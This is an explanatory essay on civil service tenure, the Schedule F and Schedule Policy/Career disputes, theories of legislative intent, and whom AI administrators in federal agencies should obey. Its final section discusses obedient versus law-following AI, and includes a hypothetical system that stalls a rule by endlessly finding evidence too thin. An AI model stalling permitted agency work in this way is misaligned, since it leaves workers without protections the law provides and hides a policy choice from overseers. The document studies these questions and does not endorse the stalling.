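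Ash and colleagues argue that divided government matters more than fear of losing office. In their model, experts know the right level for a policy, but one party always wants it somewhat lower and the other somewhat higher. Suppose the parties want a river limit 5 units below and 5 units above what the experts would choose, and each controls one chamber. Neither will delegate the decision to staff who obey a governor from the other party. If they settle on a compromise themselves, they have to guess at the science. Neutral staff would miss each party's target by 5 units, which is no worse on average than an uninformed compromise and usually better. Both chambers can therefore gain from a civil service even if neither party fears the next election.

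One study tested this on states in the second half of the twentieth century. It accounted for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all states in the same year, which makes it more convincing than a trend line. States with divided governments were more likely to adopt reform, especially when different parties held the two chambers. But divided government cannot explain reform in states where a weakening party controlled the whole government. Fear of losing office and divided government probably explain reform in different states, though close elections can lead to both.

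### Other countries

Barbara Geddes's 1994 study of Latin America argued that both parties would be better off with a competent government, but neither wants to give up patronage jobs while its rival keeps them. She expected reform where electoral competition was high, which resembles de Figueiredo's finding that rivals can most easily keep a truce when they are equally likely to win.

Electoral uncertainty can also make a government less willing to grant tenure. If our coalition faces a close election, campaigning by its 200 inspectors could decide the result, and they have a strong reason to campaign as long as defeat would cost them their jobs. Tenure would remove that reason when the coalition most needed their help. We therefore expect a government to grant tenure once it thinks it will lose, but not while the race is close. In countries where public employees do much of the campaigning,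 a measure of how close elections are could easily fail to distinguish these two situations.

*When the Victor Cannot Claim the Spoils* (2016), a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, notes that merit-based hiring is rare in developing countries because most executives prefer patronage. As the title suggests, it attributes reform to institutions that prevent executives from controlling government jobs. A president who does not control the jobs gives up little by ending patronage.

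Fear of defeat may also not be enough to produce reform without support from outside the state. CDDRL's *The Political Origins of Civil Service Reform in the Americas* compares the United States and Argentina using archives, staff censuses and firing rates. It found that reform struggled in Argentina because no constituency independent of the state supported it, as merchants had in the United States in 1883.

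### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

The main current dispute over tenure in the United States concerns an exception in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. Most career employees can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the act excludes posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Past administrations mainly applied this phrase to political appointees.

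On October 21, 2020, thirteen days before the election he lost, President Trump issued an executive order creating "Schedule F", a new category for career officials in policy-related jobs. Employees in this category would lose their protection from dismissal. Few agencies had submitted lists of posts to reclassify by the time President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

In April 2024 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal employment, tried to stop a later president from reviving Schedule F, a job category created by a 2020 executive order that would have removed dismissal protections from career employees in policy-related jobs. The order had applied a statutory phrase, "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating," to those jobs. The 2024 rule reserved the phrase for political appointees and let employees appeal if an agency moved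 them into an unprotected category against their will.

Trump restored the plan on his first day back in office, renamed it Schedule Policy/Career, and declared key parts of the 2024 rule inoperative. The personnel office formally removed the rule's protections in February 2026, effective March 9. On June 3 Trump signed an order that moved the first employees into the schedule.

| Measure | Legal form | What happened to it |
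|---|---|---|
| Schedule F, October 2020 | Executive order | Biden revoked it after three months |
| Biden's revocation, January 2021 | Executive order | Trump reversed it after four years |
| Protective rule, April 2024 | Agency rule | A new rule removed its protections in under two years |
| Schedule Policy/Career, 2025 and 2026 | Executive orders and agency rule | Employees and unions have challenged it in court |

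Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the June order, held by about 8,000 employees at 54 major agencies. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, said 97 percent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The order listed 137 positions at the White House budget office, which had 518 employees, and 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which had more than 74,000.

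The government had estimated that it would move about 50,000 positions. In June a senior official said there were no plans to add more, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert and other agencies had begun advertising jobs in the new category.

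### The case for the change and the case against it

The government argues that an elected president relies on career officials to carry out policy, so voters do not get what they chose if those officials resist. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), the proposal for the new rule, accepted that most employees do their jobs faithfully but argued that many others advance their own political preferences and that the appeals process makes them very hard to remove. The final rule adds that agencies will still fill these posts on merit, and that the reformers of 1883 deliberately kept civil servants removable at will.

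Critics, including Protect Democracy in its *Amended Complaint* (2026), reply that Congress wrote the exception for political appointees. Bednar found that much of the June list consisted of managers of budgets, purchasing and staff, along with some epidemiologists and other scientists whose part in making policy was unclear. He also argues that removing employees' existing tenure without notice or a hearing may violate their constitutional right to due process. Justice Connection (2026), in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*, warns that presidents could dismiss employees for their actual or perceived political beliefs.

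The government is right that the Pendleton Act of 1883 did not create modern tenure, but the comparison leaves out the act's penalties for officials who dismissed covered employees for refusing political work. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that policy-influencing posts fall outside the law under which an independent office investigates political and other improper personnel decisions. The new rule tells agencies to write their own policies against such decisions, so an employee would have to rely on the agency that made the decision to enforce its own policy.

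The dispute also shows a limit of the theory about departing governments. Trump tried to remove tenure just before an election he might lose, when the theory predicts that he would protect friendly staff. That makes sense if he expected career staff to side with his opponents, as his administration has argued. In the earlier two-period example, even a coalition certain to lose gains nothing from insulating staff whose aims are far enough from its own. A departing government will want to protect officials it chose or at least agrees with, and Republican presidents have increasingly thought that career staff meet neither condition.

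### The lawsuits

The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump restored the plan in 2025, and the court paused the case pending a final rule. Mealey's *Federal Worker Union Amends Day 1 EO Complaint* (2026) reported that the union amended its complaint two weeks after the June order. A coalition of other unions and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility sued in Maryland. The case that Protect Democracy is helping to bring for the Government Accountability Project and others was still undecided in late October.

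Bednar suggests that the administration started with senior managers partly because they fit the statute's wording best. If the courts accept that group, the government can argue for adding others later.

The administration has also dismissed some employees who still had tenure, claiming that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire them regardless of the statute. One was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. In April 2026 Judge Jesse Furman let her bring her case in federal district court. SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman* quotes him as saying that neither he nor the parties had found any such dismissal between 1883 and 1978.

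In October Furman ruled that these firings violated both the separation of powers and civil service law, and in December another judge allowed a fired immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts disagree, even tenure that Congress wrote into law will give some officials little protection.

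### Protection without a statute

The 2024 rule lasted longer than Schedule F because removing a rule normally requires notice and comment, while revoking an executive order does not. The Office of Personnel Management received 40,500 comments, 94 percent of them opposed to removing the protections, and removed them anyway. Trump had been back in office for more than sixteen months when he moved the first employees.

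The rule probably caused only part of that delay. Agencies also had to choose positions, and the administration wanted an order that could survive in court. Meanwhile, the administration cut staff through buyouts and layoffs, which the rule did not prevent. A departing government can use a rule like this to delay an opponent for part of a term, but the rule cannot protect employees for long from a president determined to repeal it.

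Biden's supporters tried to block Schedule F by statute, and the House passed a bill in September 2022, but the Senate never voted on it. The veto points that make a civil service law hard to repeal also kept Congress from closing the exception in the 1978 act. Presidents could therefore keep contesting the exception's meaning through executive orders and rules.

The orders of the 1880s and 1890s had no stronger legal basis than the 2024 rule, yet most of the posts they covered stayed under the merit system. At the time, the parties disagreed mainly about whose supporters should have the jobs, and a new president could put a supporter in a post and then protect it. The current dispute is about whether senior career officials should have tenure at all, so replacing a few of them does not settle it.

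Schedule Policy/Career is easy to reverse for much the same reason that it was easy to start. Under the February rule, the president decides which posts belong in it, rather than the personnel office, and current case law exempts presidents from the comment procedure that agencies must follow. A new president could restore tenure to all 8,000 employees by order, but could not so easily bring back experienced officials who had already left.

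## Whose intent counts when a statute is a bargain

The dispute over Schedule Policy/Career is partly about what Congress meant by one phrase in a 1978 law. Officials and judges face such questions constantly, and they are usually advised to serve the legislature's intent. That is hard if some of the people who shaped a law wanted it to work and others wanted it to fail.

Suppose Congress passed a workplace safety act thirty years ago. Its opening clause tells an agency to protect every worker from serious harm, but another clause, which manufacturers asked for, forbids the agency to issue any rule until it has held hearings, paid for an outside review and completed "a thorough study of the harm to workers". (OSHA's real history is more complicated.) The agency now suspects that a common solvent damages nerves. It can issue a rule in three years if animal experiments count as a thorough study,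 but it will need eight if it also has to follow exposed workers. The solvent injures about 100 workers a year, so the five extra years would mean about 500 more injuries.

### Whether a legislature has an intent

Kenneth Shepsle called legislative intent an oxymoron in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and combining their preferences may not produce a consistent ranking of the options.

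Suppose the committee that wrote the act had three equal groups. Union allies most wanted a short study, then a long one, then no act. Moderates most wanted a long study, then no act, then a short study. Allies of small manufacturers most wanted no act, but they preferred a short study to a long one because it would spare them years of uncertainty. A majority then prefers a short study to a long one, a long one to no act, and no act to a short study. If the chair first asks members to choose between a short study and no act, they choose no act. They then choose a long study over no act, and the long study becomes law even though two-thirds of the committee prefer a short one. Either of the other options could have won if the chair had ordered the votes differently.

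Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo, in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, call results of this kind a bombshell for legal scholars. But doubts about intent are widely shared. Manning (2015) points out that most rival theories of interpretation also start from the premise that nobody can find out what "Congress" decided in a hard case.

McNollgast (1994), in *Legislative Intent*, replied that a bargain can have a meaning even if another bargain could have beaten it. A union contract still has a meaning even if a majority of members would have voted for terms that nobody put to them. This is a good answer to the strongest version of Shepsle's claim, but it does not explain how to find a statute's meaning.

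### Enforcing the original deal

William Landes and Richard Posner proposed in 1975 that independent courts enforce the deal that interest groups originally made with the legislature. Ignoring interest, a law that brings an industry $1 million a year is worth about $5 million to it if judges will follow a new majority's wishes in five years, and about $30 million if they will enforce the original terms for thirty. Groups will therefore offer legislators more when judges do not answer to the politicians now in office. On this view, life tenure for judges protects statutes in general from later majorities, as insulation protects a single agency.

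In the solvent case, a judge would ask what each side got from the bargain. If manufacturers dropped their opposition in return for a study of exposed workers, the agency must do the study, despite the 500 injuries.

It is less clear why judges would enforce the old deal, since judges independent enough to ignore today's politicians can ignore the deal too. McNollgast suggests that judges who stray too far risk losing jurisdiction or resources, but that threat comes from the current Congress, which may not want the deal enforced either.

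### The members whose votes were needed

McNollgast proposed a way to work out what the enacting coalition had agreed to, first in a 1992 article and then in the 1994 one. A statute, like a contract, has gaps because foreseeing every case would take too much time. They argued that a court should fill those gaps as the coalition would have, giving the most weight to the members who could have stopped the bill.

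To find these members, a reader traces the bill's path through Congress. They include the committee and subcommittee chairs who let it through, the party leaders who scheduled it, and the moderates who completed the majority. The president's intent also counts, unless Congress had the votes to override a veto. Members who opposed the bill on key votes or tried to gut it with amendments do not count, even if they voted for it at the end.

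The reader then has to separate evidence from "cheap talk", meaning statements that take no effort to make and carry no penalty if false. Representative Ken Hechler once illustrated the problem by inserting remarks in the official record of a debate while admitting that he was in his office typing them. McNollgast would ignore such remarks, along with minority reports and the statements presidents issue when they sign bills. Accepted and rejected amendments are better evidence because members had to spend time and votes on them. The answers of a floor manager, the member who steers a bill through debate for the majority, are also better evidence because a manager who misleads colleagues may lose the position, or their trust on the next bill.

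Suppose 54 senators supported the safety act from the start, six moderates joined only after the proof clause was added, and 40 senators voted against it. The 54 could not end debate alone, so the moderates' understanding of the clause matters most. A judge initially sees a 60 percent chance that animal experiments were meant to be enough and a 40 percent chance that the act requires a study of workers. The judge then learns that one of the moderates asked the floor manager before voting whether animal experiments would be enough, and the manager said no. If floor managers answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, the chance that the act requires a study of workers rises to 86 percent.

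McNollgast used the method to judge two rulings that pleased environmentalists. In the 1972 clean-air case, the judge relied on a preface that stated the goal to "protect and enhance" air quality. The act's strongest supporters had written the preface, but they had accepted limits in later sections to win over legislators from undeveloped regions. Those legislators would accept strict controls on new factories but not a ban on any noticeable worsening of clean air. McNollgast therefore thought the ruling was wrong.

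The other ruling, *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), required the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental effects at every stage of licensing a nuclear plant, even if nobody had raised them. The Senate had replaced a required environmental "finding" with a "detailed statement" to settle a dispute between Senators Jackson and Muskie, and had told its negotiators to keep the change. McNollgast thought the judge had read this bargain correctly.

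In *The positive political theory of legislative history*, Rodriguez applied the same approach to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its supporters needed two-thirds of the Senate to end a filibuster by southern Democrats, so they had to satisfy Republicans led by Everett Dirksen. Among other changes, Dirksen required that the bill no longer give the new employment commission power to sue employers. A reader who consulted only the bill's champions would not learn why the commission began so weak.

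The method has an odd result when opponents help design an agency. If the 40 senators wrote the proof clause to obstruct the agency, but the moderates accepted it because they wanted accurate rules, only the moderates' reason counts. Yet if a few of the 40 had voted yes to prevent a stronger bill, their wish to obstruct would count too.

### Contradictions that legislators leave on purpose

McNollgast's method assumes that the statute reflects a compromise. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, object that rivals who cannot agree may knowingly put both sides' language into a law. They compare this to preferring an even chance of winning $100 over a certain $50.

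Such a gamble is easy to explain if both sides are optimistic. Suppose the unions want a court to rule that animal experiments are enough, the manufacturers want it to rule that they are not, and each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Both would prefer the lawsuit to a compromise halfway between their positions, so they leave "thorough" undefined and pass the act.

In that case, the coalition has no answer for a judge to discover. Jorgensen and Shepsle add that silence can be deliberate too, so a judge who fills a gap may be overriding a decision to leave it open. They also doubt that floor managers are always reliable, since one who is about to retire has little reason to protect a reputation.

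By McNollgast's own figures, if the House and Senate floor managers give opposite answers and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is an 81 percent chance that both are telling the truth and the coalition never resolved its disagreement.

### The text and no further

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, thought judges should stop looking for the bargain behind a statute's words. His 1983 article was about when a court should interpret a statute and when it should hold that the statute does not apply. *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives* treats that article as a foundation of textualism, which gives priority to the enacted words. In *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, Easterbrook (1994) argued that compromises "have no spirit; they just are." For example, a judge might try to improve a law's enforcement by letting private citizens sue under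 it, when the law could pass only with weak enforcement.

The agency therefore cannot skip the study, even if workers would be safer without the delay. A hostile government also cannot require the agency to show that benefits exceed costs, because the manufacturers never got such a test into the act.

Easterbrook would follow the text even when legislators' wishes are clear. In 1989 his court had to decide whether people could move pending bankruptcy cases to a new chapter of the bankruptcy code. The statute did not allow it, but the congressional report on the bill explained in detail when they could. Someone may have sent the president the wrong draft. The court enforced the statute because only the draft the president received had gone through the constitutional process.

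McNollgast objects that narrow readings force legislators to spend more effort on details. Easterbrook thinks the opposite, that environmental laws are so detailed partly because legislators feared that judges would replace specific rules with general aims. Neither settles what "thorough" means. Easterbrook admits that some texts contain no answer, and in those cases he would turn to another source of rules, such as the agency itself.

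### The stated public purpose

Jonathan Macey started from a similar view of interest groups but wanted judges to use a law's stated purpose against them. In a 1986 article, he observed that groups often hide private benefits in laws presented as serving the public. If judges interpret such laws to serve their stated purpose, a group has to make its private benefit explicit in the law to be sure of getting it, and a law that does so is harder to pass.

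Under Macey's approach, the agency could not ignore the proof clause, because it is stated openly in the statute. But a judge would interpret "thorough" in light of the aim of protecting workers, and would probably accept the animal experiments. To get a five-year delay next time, the manufacturers would have to ask for it openly, and legislators who had promised safer workplaces would have to defend it.

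This is attractive for future laws, but it changes the terms of old ones. The six moderates may have voted for the act because they expected a longer study. It is also hard to decide which clauses are private deals. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, argues that nobody can show a group has too much influence without first deciding what the right outcome would have been. For example, a judge who describes eight years of proof as obstruction already has a view of how much evidence a rule needs.

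In *Economics, Politics, and the Reading of Statutes and the Constitution*, Posner thought the conflict between the interest-group view and the search for a public purpose was only apparent, because courts had generally been realistic about legislation. The solvent case suggests the conflict is real, since the two approaches could lead to results five years apart.

### Why obey a coalition that has left office

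Suppose voters have just elected a president who promised to act on dangerous chemicals. An official who insists on the longer study because six senators wanted it thirty years ago seems to be obeying retired and dead senators instead of the elected government. The proof clause's survival doesn't show that people still want it, because 41 senators can usually block its repeal. The clean-air ruling survived in Congress for a similar reason.

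The rule-of-law reply is that winning the presidency does not confer the power to change statutes, which the Constitution gives to both chambers and the president together. If officials treated an election as if it had amended a statute, the president's opponents could do the same four years later, and a factory owner deciding whether to replace the ventilation could not tell what the law would require. As Easterbrook puts it, "Meaning does not follow the election returns." Citizens who dislike the proof clause can still elect legislators to repeal it.

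The reply is strong for words Congress enacted but much weaker for understandings among legislators. A factory owner can read the act but can hardly be expected to know what a floor manager once told a senator. Easterbrook also argues that a Congress's authority ends with its term, so judges should not ask how it would have answered a question it never decided. If the act lets the agency choose which chemical to study first, the old coalition's unwritten wishes are not a good reason for officials to ignore the president's priorities.

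### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, American courts gave the administration in office some power over what unclear statutes meant. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court let President Reagan's EPA treat a whole factory as a single source of pollution, although the Carter administration had interpreted the same law more strictly. Judges had to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute, partly because presidents, unlike judges, answer to voters. The Court recognized that Congress might have left the law unclear on purpose, because the two sides could not agree and each took its chances with the agency.

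Under *Chevron*, one administration could have accepted animal experiments and the next could have demanded a study of workers, and both might have won in court. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice Roberts held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and that it has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. Judges may still learn from the agency's view, especially if that view draws on expertise or the agency has held it consistently since the law was new.

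A court would now decide what "thorough" means, and a new president could not change the answer by reinterpreting the act. A court's reading is generally final unless Congress amends the law (Congressional Research Service 2018). *After Courts* counts *Loper Bright* among rulings that, within a few days, damaged the administrative state's powers more than the Court had in almost a century.

Dissenting in *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan argued that Congress would usually prefer an agency to settle such questions, because many of them, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", depend on science or policy. McNollgast distinguishes theories that give the last word on law to elected representatives, to judges or to experts. *Chevron* justified deference to agencies by both their expertise and their accountability to an elected president, and *Loper Bright* gave more power to judges.

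The ruling does not specify whose intent judges should look for. A judge who follows Macey and a judge who follows McNollgast could disagree about the solvent, and both could claim to have found the best meaning. Unions and manufacturers who leave "thorough" undefined therefore still take a risk, but the outcome depends more on which judges hear the case than on who wins the presidency.

Congress can still expressly let the agency choose. If the act required "a study that the agency considers adequate", a court would check only that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. A coalition could write such a clause if it trusts future presidents, but it should specify the study in the act if it fears them.

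Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorisation before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* examines a version associated with Justice Barrett, which rests on the claim that Congress does not intend to hide such powers in a statute. But rivals may leave an important question vague because they cannot settle it. If judges then presume that Congress gave the agency no power to act, the side that wanted no rule prevails.

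## Whom an AI administrator should obey

Courts settle what a statute means only when somebody sues. Otherwise officials decide, and agencies have begun to use AI administrators, AI systems that do some of the officials' work, such as drafting rules or deciding cases. Whoever sets up such a system has to choose whom it obeys when the president, the legislators who passed the statute and the courts disagree.

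### AI in federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) completed the latest federal AI inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* adds that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", including 329 at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department.

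The inventory is a rough guide at best. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly by listing research projects it had left out before. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need not list every use of ordinary commercial products. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. The category may therefore exclude an AI summary that an official reads before signing a denial.

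Some of these systems already check agencies' work against the president's wishes. Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, suggested that AI could compare agencies' work with executive orders and memos to keep it consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

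Other AI systems help write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI on one unpublished aviation rule. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a full draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. One employee recalled that, at a staff demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulation itself.

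Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyse public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

A tool called SweetREX went further, if accounts of it are right. An undergraduate working for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) created it to find rules to repeal. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* describes how DOGE used it on more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and how staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. But Public Citizen, a consumer group, considers it unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool this way. For McCubbins and colleagues,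 Congress assigns the burden of proof by statute. Requiring staff to justify disagreeing with the tool would let an executive office assign that burden inside an agency, with only software and an instruction to staff.

Outsiders can seldom tell when an agency has used AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, so potential challengers do not know which rules to challenge. Agency staff may not be checking its output closely either. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) reports that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

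### One president's preferences in every decision

Presidents have never controlled the executive branch as fully as some constitutional lawyers think they should, because one person cannot supervise millions of employees. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argued that AI could remove this practical limit. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their memos and proposals against it. Rozenshtein thinks presidents have had time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential view on a wetlands permit or an organic food label.

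Rozenshtein's model would give a president a different kind of control from dismissal, because it would correct a decision before anyone made it. Even after *Trump v. Slaughter* and Schedule Policy/Career, a president has to find out about disobedience before firing someone for it.

Rozenshtein suggests keeping the model accurate by showing the president a sample of its decisions. That would catch common errors but not rare ones. If the model gets one decision in a thousand wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a mistake. The people who train the model could also bias it on small matters without the president noticing. In principal-agent theory, this would be bureaucratic drift, with White House technicians as the agents instead of career staff.

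The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith raised other doubts in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein. He pointed out that by discussing a problem, agencies learn things that the president never knew, and he doubted that the government could build such a system within five years. Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than the officials it replaces. He expected it to work first on narrow decisions. For example, a president could run every asylum application through one scoring model and make the model harsher or more lenient.

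DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to a single model that advises the president. That could make presidents better informed, but they would still need people or systems in the agencies to carry out their decisions.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) describe what the government would lose if perfectly obedient systems took over work from human officials. Officials may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them for refusing, because a later president might prosecute them, or because the order disgusts them. A system built only to obey has none of these reasons. By default it will not tip off a journalist or a congressional committee, and it may carry out the order before a judge can stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government,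 and they accept that helping presidents carry out their programmes has real benefits.

Obedient AI systems could leave a coalition that expects to lose office much worse off, because they eliminate bureaucratic drift but also remove the coalition's protection from coalitional drift. In the earlier two-period example, suppose the staff want a policy of 0.3, the opponents have an even chance of winning, and policy falls halfway between what the staff and the governing side want. The coalition's expected loss is about 0.25. If obedient systems replace the staff, policy follows whoever governs, and the expected loss rises to 0.5. O'Keefe and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from the theory.

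Goldsmith also asked why greater presidential control would be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and suggested that "dictatorship" is the wrong word if the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein answered that nobody is sure how to make the AI obey the law, and that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may reflect what voters want better than the president does alone. The theory of structural choice partly supports Goldsmith, because officials who resist a president often pursue their own aims. It also gives a reason for caution, because an obedient system might help a president get around statutes that earlier elected legislators and presidents passed.

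### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principal. A henchman might respect the speed limit while smuggling drugs, because a traffic stop would ruin the plan.

The proposal gives priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic rules on injuring others. It does not require perfect obedience to every law, and it lets an agent take some legal risk. The case for it is strongest in government work. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of later punishment deters them less than it deters private companies. It may therefore be better to require a demonstration that a system follows the law before an agency can use it.

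Someone still has to tell the system what the law means. In February 2025, President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. A system that relied on those opinions would follow the president's lawyers and offer Congress little protection from the president. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry about biased opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

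A June 2026 national security memorandum, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable" and that complies with laws, policies and guidance. These aims conflict when a president directs a system to act unlawfully.

Refusing unlawful orders also does little against a president who wants an agency to do nothing. A law-following AI could refuse to write an illegal repeal, but it could not sign a rule or make an agency's head open an investigation. In 2025, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to stop work. If law-following AI had replaced those staff, it might have pointed out the bureau's legal duties, but someone would still have had to go to court.

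### The solvent rule under four loyalties

Under the invented workplace statute, the solvent rule takes three years if animal experiments count as "a thorough study" and eight if the agency must also follow exposed workers. Suppose an AI administrator collects the evidence, judges whether it is thorough enough and drafts the rule, which the agency's head can sign or shelve.

| The system is loyal to | If the president wants a quick rule | If the president wants no rule |
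|---|---|---|
| The president | Accepts the animal experiments | Keeps finding the evidence too thin |
| The enacting coalition | Waits for the study of exposed workers | Accepts the evidence once that study is done |
| The text as courts read it | Waits for whatever study courts require | Accepts the evidence once that study is done |
| The stated purpose | Accepts the animal experiments | Accepts the animal experiments |

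A system loyal to the president changes its reading of "thorough" when a new president takes office. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge need not defer to the new reading. But if a system keeps asking for one more experiment, it may never issue a final decision that the unions can challenge.

AI would make the enacting coalition's intent easier to research, because it can read decades of hearings and votes quickly. It would soon find the floor manager's answer about animal experiments, for example. But if the two sides left "thorough" vague on purpose, there was never an agreement to find. Ascher warns that language models' answers sound confident whether or not they are right, and tend to be what users want to hear. Asking a model the same question more than once, as Ascher suggests, would expose some random errors, but ten identical answers would not prove that the coalition had agreed on anything.

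If no court has ruled on the clause, a system loyal to the text has to predict what a court would do. Suppose manufacturers would sue over a rule that relied on animal experiments, the lawsuit would suspend the rule for a year, and the agency has money for only one study at a time. If the agency wins, the rule takes effect after four years. If it loses, it has to spend five more years following workers, and the rule takes effect after nine. Finishing the worker study before issuing the rule, which is the cautious course, takes eight years.

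Going ahead early is faster on average if the chance of winning is above 20 percent. At 40 percent, the average wait is seven years, a year less than with the cautious course, which means about 100 fewer injuries. But a system that always follows the more likely reading of the law would wait, because the agency would probably lose, while one that may take some legal risk, as *Law-Following AI* allows, could go ahead. Unions and manufacturers would have reason to fight over how much risk the system may take, although few voters would hear of the setting.

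A system that followed the act's stated purpose would help workers most and give the least weight to what the six moderates thought they had voted for. Human officials would probably read the proof clause differently from one another, while a single AI system would apply one reading to every chemical, and one change to that system could remove most of the clause's effect. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist, and note that either choice would take effect automatically and at scale.

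The arguments that officials should obey the text of a statute over presidential orders, and follow the president where the statute leaves a choice open, seem just as good for AI systems. The hard cases are vague words like "thorough", because the system's interpretation may settle the matter for years before a court reviews it.

### Developers, contracts and neutrality

Agencies mostly buy their models from companies that have already decided how the models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of whoever builds an application with the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users, but this order is not strict.

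Both companies also set limits that customers cannot remove. OpenAI tells its models not to take illegal actions. Anthropic wants Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, because such attempts used to need many soldiers and officials who could refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about obedient agents. However, Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and the company can train specialised models under different rules.

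Neither company designed its ranking for disputes between a president and Congress, but the rankings could affect them. In an agency, the agency or its contractor would build the application, and the user would often be a career official. If a political appointee approves the application's standing instructions and a toxicologist asks the questions, the model will normally give the appointee's instructions more weight. This is an inference from the companies' rules, but it suggests that who may write those instructions will become a structural choice worth fighting over.

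The government is also trying to influence the models through its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports worries about bias in Grok, the model from Musk's AI company. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause with its own standards for ideological output. Notice & Comment explains that the clause could bind contractors directly, which OMB's memos cannot do. Technology companies objected that parts of the clause were too vague.

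"Neutral" may prove as contestable as "thorough". An administration could use the word to stop a company from building its own politics into a model, or to replace those politics with the administration's. The next president could then redefine it with a new order, as presidents have repeatedly changed which career posts have tenure.

Buying a model and cancelling its contract also resemble hiring and dismissing staff. Government Executive reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. The inventory had listed Claude, Anthropic's model, 25 times.

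A company's refusals can protect a programme somewhat as professional norms do when a hydrologist refuses to falsify a reading. But the enacting coalition did not choose the company's rules, and the company can change them. Ascher leaves open whether tools controlled by powerful private companies should have any substantive part in making policy.

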